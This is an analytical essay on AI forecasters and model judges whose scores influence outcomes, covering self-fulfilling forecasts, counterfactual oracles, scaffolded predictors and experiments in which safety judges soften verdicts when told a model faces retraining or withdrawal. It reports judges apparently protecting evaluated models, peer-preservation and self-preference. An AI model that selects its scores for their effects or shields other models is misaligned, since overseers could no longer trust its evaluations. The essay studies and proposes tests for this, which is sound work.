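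Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that makes honesty the unique best policy when forecasts have no effects, would not guarantee self-consistent forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every such rule, people could respond in a way that leaves exactly one self-consistent forecast but makes some other forecast score higher. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. The quadratic rule, which penalises the squared error, makes things worse for the filter trials, because the forecaster would do best by announcing 0 or 1 when the resulting chance is 0.2 or 0.8 respectively.

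With only two possible outcomes, someone who knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the world can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But the rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, as when an evaluator predicts which of five questions will attract the most citations, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth.

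Whether an evaluator would respond to this incentive depends on how developers train it, even if the scoring rule stays the same. Suppose it gives filter trials 0.6, and 56% of them do well. Training that treats those outcomes as a fixed record will lower the forecast toward 0.56. Training that tries out different forecasts in the world and reinforces the best-scoring ones will raise it, because 0.65 has a better expected log score than 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend the first approach, which holds the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast. Under suitable conditions, repeating it leads to a self-consistent forecast, but which one depends on accidents such as the starting point.

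In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Demski explores these worries through an informal story about a prediction machine, which he relates to oracles and inner optimizers. Some people reply that an ordinary predictor maximises correctness without considering the effect of its answer, so developers would have to build the manipulation in. That is right about the first kind of training, but a search can favour self-fulfilling forecasts even when nothing rewards influence. For example, a language model might write many drafts of a story in which someone makes a forecast and then learns the result, and drop the least plausible drafts. If a story is implausible when a wise forecaster turns out to be wrong, the surviving drafts will mostly contain forecasts that came true, including some that came true because someone made them.

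The foundation therefore has to distinguish an evaluator that influences research from one that selects its scores for that influence. For the filter trials, it can compare the scores with the results. A retrained evaluator whose scores have stabilized gives 0.5 and the observed rate is 50%, while one that exploits its influence gives 0.83 and the observed rate is 70%. The comparison is less useful under the funding cutoff, where 0.3 and 0.7 would both prove accurate. An evaluator could reach 0.7 because of its starting point or because that score gets the trials funded, and its record would look the same either way.

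### Scores that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs for safe oracles. The simpler one restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people already consider safe. The Judge nearly meets this condition if the foundation ignores its reasoning and reads only the A or B. People are unlikely to release a superintelligence because of one letter, but it is enough to redirect a grant, so this design doesn't address the foundation's problem.

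Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a foundation asking such an oracle which research project to fund. The foundation couldn't judge the answer by looking at that project alone, so they suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice turns out. They add that this assessment can be entirely subjective. The foundation gets a fair comparison, but the oracle is rewarded for the effects of its answer. It would get as much reward for a project that merely impressed the board as for one that deserved to. Armstrong and O'Rourke can accept this because their safety argument relies on the short list of answers, and they already assume that the oracle pursues reward.

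Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to influence readers. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small probability of an "erasure event". The oracle's answer then stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays the reward. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

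*R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer *o* with the true value *F*. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. Manipulating readers can't raise its reward, provided that the automatic system is itself secure.

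A counterfactual oracle would give the filter trials a score of 0.2. Once the foundation published that score, the chance would rise to 0.32, so the answers people read would be systematically wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would have remained accurate after publication, was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

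Besides reducing accuracy, this design limits the oracle's training data. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the foundation hid one score in twenty, a yearly list of four hundred questions would produce twenty usable results, each after a long wait. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment works stays hidden, someone must still test the treatment. The foundation would likewise have to let some studies go ahead without knowing their scores, so that the oracle had results to learn from.

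The charity also couldn't safely consult a second oracle whenever the first one's answer stayed hidden, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Several charities using similar evaluators would unintentionally create the same problem, since hiding one charity's score wouldn't hide the others.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the answer is erased only in the "planning world", the model of events that the system uses to work out its answer. Nobody has to hide a real answer, but the forecast is only as accurate as the system's model of a world in which nobody reads its answer.

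The inaccuracy matters if the foundation wants to know what its endorsement would achieve, but 0.2 is the right answer if it wants to know how researchers would value filter trials without its influence. Counterfactual answers are especially suitable for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that prove false because people acted on them. For example, an evaluator might predict that a field will lose most of its researchers within ten years if nobody intervenes, and the foundation could then fund the field to prevent that loss.

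### Choosing among accurate answers

Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences, by requiring consequence invariance. Their predictor can forecast the effects of its own published answers, whereas a counterfactual oracle ignores those effects.

To do this, it has to treat a published answer as an intervention. If the foundation learns that a careful evaluator gave a paper 0.9, that is evidence about the paper, which probably has a strong abstract. If a clerk types 0.9 by mistake, the number is no evidence about the paper, though readers may still react to it. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to treat its own published answers like the clerk's number, which can change the future but carries no information about the past. They write the question of what would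 happen after publishing an answer *q* as

*Q*(*y* | *x*, do(published answer = *q*))

where *Q* gives the probability of *y* in context *x*, and "do" means that something sets the answer from outside. Because the predictor doesn't learn during training from the effects of its own answers, the probabilities it is supposed to learn remain well defined even when a published answer would change the outcome.

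A separate program, which they call the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for an answer that the predictor would still give after taking publication into account:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(published answer = *q*))

For the filter trials, the scaffold could query the predictor about the result of publishing 0.2, 0.5 or 0.83. An accurate predictor would return 0.32, 0.5 and 0.70, so the scaffold would publish 0.5, the only one that matches its predicted result. That forecast would still be accurate after people read it, unlike a counterfactual oracle's. But the predictor has to model how readers respond, and past records may contain little evidence of that. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small opportunities for predictions to affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. To do this, the foundation would have to experiment on its own applicants, for example by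 publishing some scores and withholding others.

Some questions have no self-consistent answer. If a foundation funds only neglected questions, those scoring below 0.5, and the success rates are still 70% and 30%, then announcing 0.3 makes the true chance 0.7, and announcing 0.7 makes it 0.3. The true chance jumps suddenly at 0.5, which is the kind of jump that the reply to Morgenstern had to exclude. In such cases, the scaffold can publish the answer that is closest to self-consistent. Here that answer is 0.5, which would be wrong by 0.2.

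When several answers are self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose among them by explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the safer one. They state the self-consistency condition for one question at a time, but the foundation's questions compete for the same money. Suppose the foundation funds the ten highest scores out of four hundred, and a grant alone raises any question's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7. The evaluator could then give 0.7 to any ten questions and 0.3 to the other 390, and every score would prove accurate. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose the ten.

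Real questions differ in quality, so real foundations have fewer self-consistent lists to choose from. The example still shows how little accuracy can constrain an evaluator whose scores are influential. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. The foundation therefore needs a reason other than accuracy to prefer one list to another, and whoever writes the scaffold's rule is making a decision about research policy.

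### Does acting on advice make the adviser an agent?

Some people would say that an oracle, which only answers questions, is an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. If a programme officer always funds the evaluator's top ten questions, the money goes where it would if the evaluator paid it out itself, so on this view her involvement makes no difference to whether the evaluator is an agent.

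The evaluator's influence on research is a good reason to scrutinise the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show that the evaluator is directed toward any outcome. A harbour master may send ships out whenever a tide table predicts high water. The table affects when every ship sails, but its predictions would be the same if all the ships stayed in port. The evaluator is like the table if it would give the same scores whatever anyone did with them.

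The wiki page *Oracle AI* gives another argument, that selecting the few correct beliefs from the many incorrect ones is by definition a process with a goal. But that goal is only accuracy, which doesn't include a preference about who gets a grant.

The comparison with tides fails when publishing an answer can make it true. A tide table doesn't affect the tides, but researchers and funders read an evaluator's scores and can act on them. The forecaster that announced 0.83 aimed only for a good log score, and that aim led it to change which research did well. If 0.3 and 0.7 would both be accurate, the goal of accuracy doesn't determine which one the evaluator publishes. It might arrive at one because of its starting point, and it would then influence research without aiming to. But if it publishes 0.7 because that score will get the filter trials funded, it is choosing the outcome, even though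 its answer is true.

Bengio and colleagues propose to take this choice away from the predictor. In their design, any agency the system needs belongs in the scaffold's code, which people can inspect, and the predictor checks proposed outputs for danger. The foundation's scaffold might contain a rule to choose, among equally accurate lists, the one that spreads grants most evenly across fields. A board member could read the rule and propose another if she disagreed, which she couldn't do with a preference hidden among a network's parameters. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent even if its predictor isn't.

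The agency may still be hard to inspect, because the scaffold may call on an untrusted agentic model, for instance to come up with creative ideas. Some of the agency would then be in that model rather than in readable code, and safety would depend on how well the predictor recognises harmful proposals. Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds, deliberate misuse, or deployments in which several of their predictors interact. The last exclusion would apply, for example, to ten charities that each relied on such a predictor and responded to one another's grants.

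Short, readable code can also reveal little about what a system will do. The rule "fund the ten highest scores" doesn't show which fields will lose funding, just as the chess program's simple selection rule didn't show which moves it would play. Audits are also slow, like the human checks that Branwen discusses, so a foundation that has gone several years without a visible mistake will be tempted to let the scaffold choose its own tie-breaking rule.

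## Do existing model judges respond to what their scores will cause?

The closest published experiment to the consequence test is probably in *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested three safety judges, which are language models that label another model's answers safe or unsafe. It showed them the same answers several times and changed only the stated consequences for the model that wrote the answers.

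### Retraining, withdrawal and release

Gupta and colleagues collected 1,520 answers from three benchmarks. The answers were clearly safe, subtly harmful, openly harmful, or refusals. Each of three judges labelled every answer under four sets of standing instructions. The first told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. Each of the others added a short note about one consequence: developers would retrain models with low scores, withdraw them permanently, or release models with high scores to millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgments.

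The notes had their clearest effect on the subtly harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each judge labelled unsafe on the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard.

| Judge | Benchmark | No note | Retraining | Withdrawal | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
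| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that judges reliably soften their verdicts when they know the stakes, emphasising the drop from 33.1% to 23.3%. The HarmBench results support this conclusion, but on WildGuard only DeepSeek-V3 softened consistently.

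Gupta and colleagues' detailed results for all four kinds of answer support a weaker conclusion than the one in their summary. Of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, kind of answer and note, the judges became more lenient in 46, became stricter in 16, and did not change in 10. Gupta and colleagues count 58 cases of leniency, which includes ties. They also report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and note, but averaging the detailed figures gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

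Some of these shifts may also be noise. All three notes are compared with the same baseline verdicts, so a judge that happened to be unusually harsh in the baseline run would look lenient under all three. The 72 results are therefore not independent, although the significance test assumes they are. Repeating the baseline would have shown how much verdicts change by chance.

Gupta and colleagues also didn't test a note of similar length and urgency that mentioned no consequences. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) shows how such a control could work. It had judges rate 3,498 search results under identical scoring rules and varied only the tone of the surrounding request, from rude to deferential. Without a similar control, we can't tell how much of the leniency came from the stated consequences and how much from adding any note marked "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" to the instructions.

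### Why might a judge soften?

The judges may have had a goal, such as protecting the model under evaluation. Gupta and colleagues expected the release note to make judges stricter, and call the leniency they found a paradox. Leniency is surprising if the judges wanted to protect the public, but a favourable verdict helps the evaluated model in all three cases, because the model avoids retraining, avoids withdrawal or gets released.

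That goal is plausible. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers' possible explanations include patterns learned from human data and a general aversion to harming other agents.

Other results fit this goal poorly. A judge protecting the other model should respond more to permanent withdrawal than to retraining, but on the two safety benchmarks the average shift was 1.3 points for withdrawal and 2.2 for retraining. Qwen2.5-72B became stricter or stayed the same in 11 of its 12 WildGuard results. On the third benchmark, a set of ordinary questions, DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of refusals unsafe without a note and 66% with the withdrawal note, whereas a judge trying to keep the other model in service would have labelled fewer of them unsafe with the note.

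Another possibility is that the judges were imitating people. A teacher who knows that a failing grade will get a student expelled may give a borderline essay a pass. A language model trained on human writing could pick up this habit without preferring any particular outcome. The habit would mostly affect borderline cases, which is where the clearest shifts occurred. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that training on human preferences taught the judges to avoid conflict when the stakes seem high. However, they did not test human judges on the same answers, so we don't know whether people would also have been more lenient.

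A judge can also give softer verdicts by raising its cutoff for "unsafe" without changing its estimate of harm. If an unsafe verdict could shut a model down, a judge might require more evidence before giving one, as Rudner thought scientists should when mistakes are serious. Gupta and colleagues had no access to the judges' probabilities, so they couldn't tell whether a judge had raised its cutoff or lowered its estimate of the harm in the answers.

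Third, the judges may have treated the stakes as evidence of quality. If developers are considering releasing a model to millions of people, they have probably tested it already, so a judge might interpret its ambiguous answers charitably. Judges do use such hints. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that inspect records of other AI agents' work, and inserted cues about the verdict. Asserting that a record contained a particular problem influenced the judges far more than asking them to check for it. The effect was largest when the claim was attributed to an expert.

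The same experiments are evidence against a general tendency to be lenient. On four of five datasets, falsely claiming that the work had failed made more correct verdicts incorrect than falsely claiming that it had succeeded. These claims concerned the quality of the work rather than the consequences of the verdict, so the results don't contradict Gupta and colleagues. But they suggest that the direction of a judge's errors depends heavily on what the added text implies.

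Imitation and evidence therefore seem at least as plausible as a goal. Gupta and colleagues can't distinguish between the three explanations because they didn't include a condition in which a low score helped the model under evaluation.

### Reasoning that never mentions the stakes

DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning before it answers, so Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for signs that the model had considered the consequences of its scores. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and describe the judge as faking its evaluations implicitly.

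They searched for keywords, so they would have missed unusual phrasings. The count of exactly zero is more puzzling, because the keywords included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which we would expect to turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search may not have worked properly. The detailed results for this judge also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments.

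Even if the count is right, a judge's failure to mention the stakes is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because judges also fail to mention hints that have nothing to do with stakes. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached false dates and authors to answers. Judges favoured answers with recent dates, and preferred answers labelled as human work to those labelled as a language model's, but their explanations rarely mentioned either label. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 18 percentage points.

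### Judges that favour their own work

Language models are better known for overrating their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models judge medical conversations that included their own. At all four conversation lengths, each model ranked its own conversations higher than outside judges did.

Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own work may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always beats a much weaker rival can correctly choose its own answer every time and still look biased. In the medical study, Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, ranked its own longest conversations above 88.4% of the competing ones, even though it gave its own work lower scores than outside judges did.

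The preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that work with images and text, and found favouritism in nine of the twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human verdicts and unrelated judges as a baseline and still found favouritism in most pairings of a judge with the same or a related model. Scientific Judge is also Qwen-based, so it may overrate ideas from Qwen-based generators.

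Familiar style may not be the only reason model judges favour their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that judges found about equally predictable. On a ratio where 1 means no favouritism, the judges still scored 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference was stronger when a judge recognised an output as its own. This need not be self-interest, because the outputs most typical of a model would be both the easiest for it to recognise and the ones it most prefers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing the bias through response style and the data used in later training.

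If only the label on a transcript changes, real differences in quality can't explain a change in its score. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. The label shifted scores from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while Haiku 4.5, an earlier model, showed measurable favouritism. The test didn't measure whether the newer models favoured Claude's style.

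None of these studies varied the effect of a high score, so none shows a judge pursuing a goal. Suppose the foundation's evaluator gives questions from its own model family an extra half point. If it does so whether high or low scores win the grants, it has a bias, like the values that reward models inherit from pretraining. If it adds half a point when high scores win and subtracts half a point when low scores win, it is trying to get those questions funded. Both evaluators add half a point when high scores win, so a study that tests only that condition can't distinguish them.

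### Ability and effort

Researchers have measured goal-directedness more directly in models that carry out tasks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. Judging a model by its results alone would confuse a lazy expert with a hardworking beginner, so they compare its performance with what its abilities should allow:

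GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model used its relevant abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has several blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough on its own to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but actually builds towers averaging 16. Its goal-directedness is then

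(16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5

Everitt and colleagues worked out what a model could do by testing it on each part of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block, and combining the results in simulations. Their other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disruptions and irrelevant text, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

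The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the metric captures something fairly stable about each model. Newer models may score differently.

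These results don't transfer directly to an evaluator. Everitt and colleagues measure effort toward the goal in the instructions, and say they don't measure any other goals a model might have. The Judge's instructions are to name the more cited paper. If it used all its abilities to do so, it would score 1 whether or not it cared who gets a grant. The method also needs tasks that divide naturally into parts, and it isn't obvious how to divide a judgment of significance.

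In the same study, adding "really go for it" to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, while telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. Imitation could explain this, since people also try less when they think their work is pointless. The foundation's evaluator might likewise judge more carelessly when its scores are only for the archive. Its scores would then change with the stakes even though it had no preference about the grants.

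### Funding the low scores

No one appears to have published a consequence test on an evaluator of research significance. Researchers have tested how well language models' scores agree with expert reviews. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) cites several models whose scores for published articles correlate positively with experts' scores. *Prestige over merit* (2025) randomised the authors' identities in simulated peer review. Its design would suit a consequence test, but it varied who wrote a paper rather than what a favourable review would lead to.

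The foundation could run the missing experiment on its own list. The evaluator would estimate how important the board considers each question, on a scale from 0 to 10, under four announced rules. The scores would go into an archive, or questions above 5 would get grants, or questions *below* 5 would get grants, or a coin toss would decide each grant regardless of the score. For a question the board considers important, the three explanations predict different changes from the archive score:

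| Explanation | High scores get grants | Low scores get grants | Coin toss decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator wants important questions funded | Rises | Falls | No change |
| It has a habit of softening when anyone mentions grants | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| It infers that questions up for a grant must be good | Rises | Rises | Rises |

To separate the last two, the foundation could repeat the test after telling the evaluator that a computer drew the questions at random from everything submitted. Being up for a grant would then be no evidence of quality, so an evaluator that had treated it as evidence should return to its archive score, while one that softens its scores out of habit should still do so. The foundation could also give human reviewers the same announcements to find out whether they have the habit that the evaluator is supposedly imitating.

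Real scores may show a mixture of effects. Suppose an important question averages 7.0 for the archive, 7.6 when high scores get grants and 7.2 when low scores do. If the effects simply add up, half the difference between the two funding rules measures pursuit:

(7.6 − 7.2) / 2 = 0.2

The average of the two, minus the archive score, measures everything that raises the score under both rules:

(7.6 + 7.2) / 2 − 7.0 = 0.4

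Gupta and colleagues' design can't provide these two numbers separately, because a high score was good for the model under every note.

The foundation should compare the evaluator's scores with and without stakes, rather than with people's scores, because language models can be generous even when nothing is at stake. On 1,441 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that language models gave an average rating of 6.86 and human reviewers gave 5.70. Uniform generosity wouldn't change which ten questions rank highest, so the foundation should also check whether the ranking changes, which would redirect its money.

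The experiment would need a fifth announcement of the same length about something harmless, such as the colour of the folder that will hold the scores, and it would need to repeat identical requests. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) ran each item three times unchanged and five times with rewritten instructions. Repetition matters because the effects may be small. Suppose two announcements lead to different yes-or-no verdicts on 6% of items, with slightly more changes in one direction. With 150 items, as in most of Gupta and colleagues' results, the standard error of the net shift is about 2 percentage points, which is as large as most of their average shifts. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 2,400 items.

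Unchanged scores would mean little if the evaluator couldn't use the funding rule even when asked to. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 safety judges and found that they were generally unlikely to change their evaluations when new information or a new definition of safety conflicted with their assumptions.

If scores fall when low scores get grants, the evaluator would be choosing its scores for their effect on the grants, and the foundation could no longer rely on them as estimates of what its board values. That would hold even if it learned to do so by imitating reviewers who game the system to help good projects, as it may well have.
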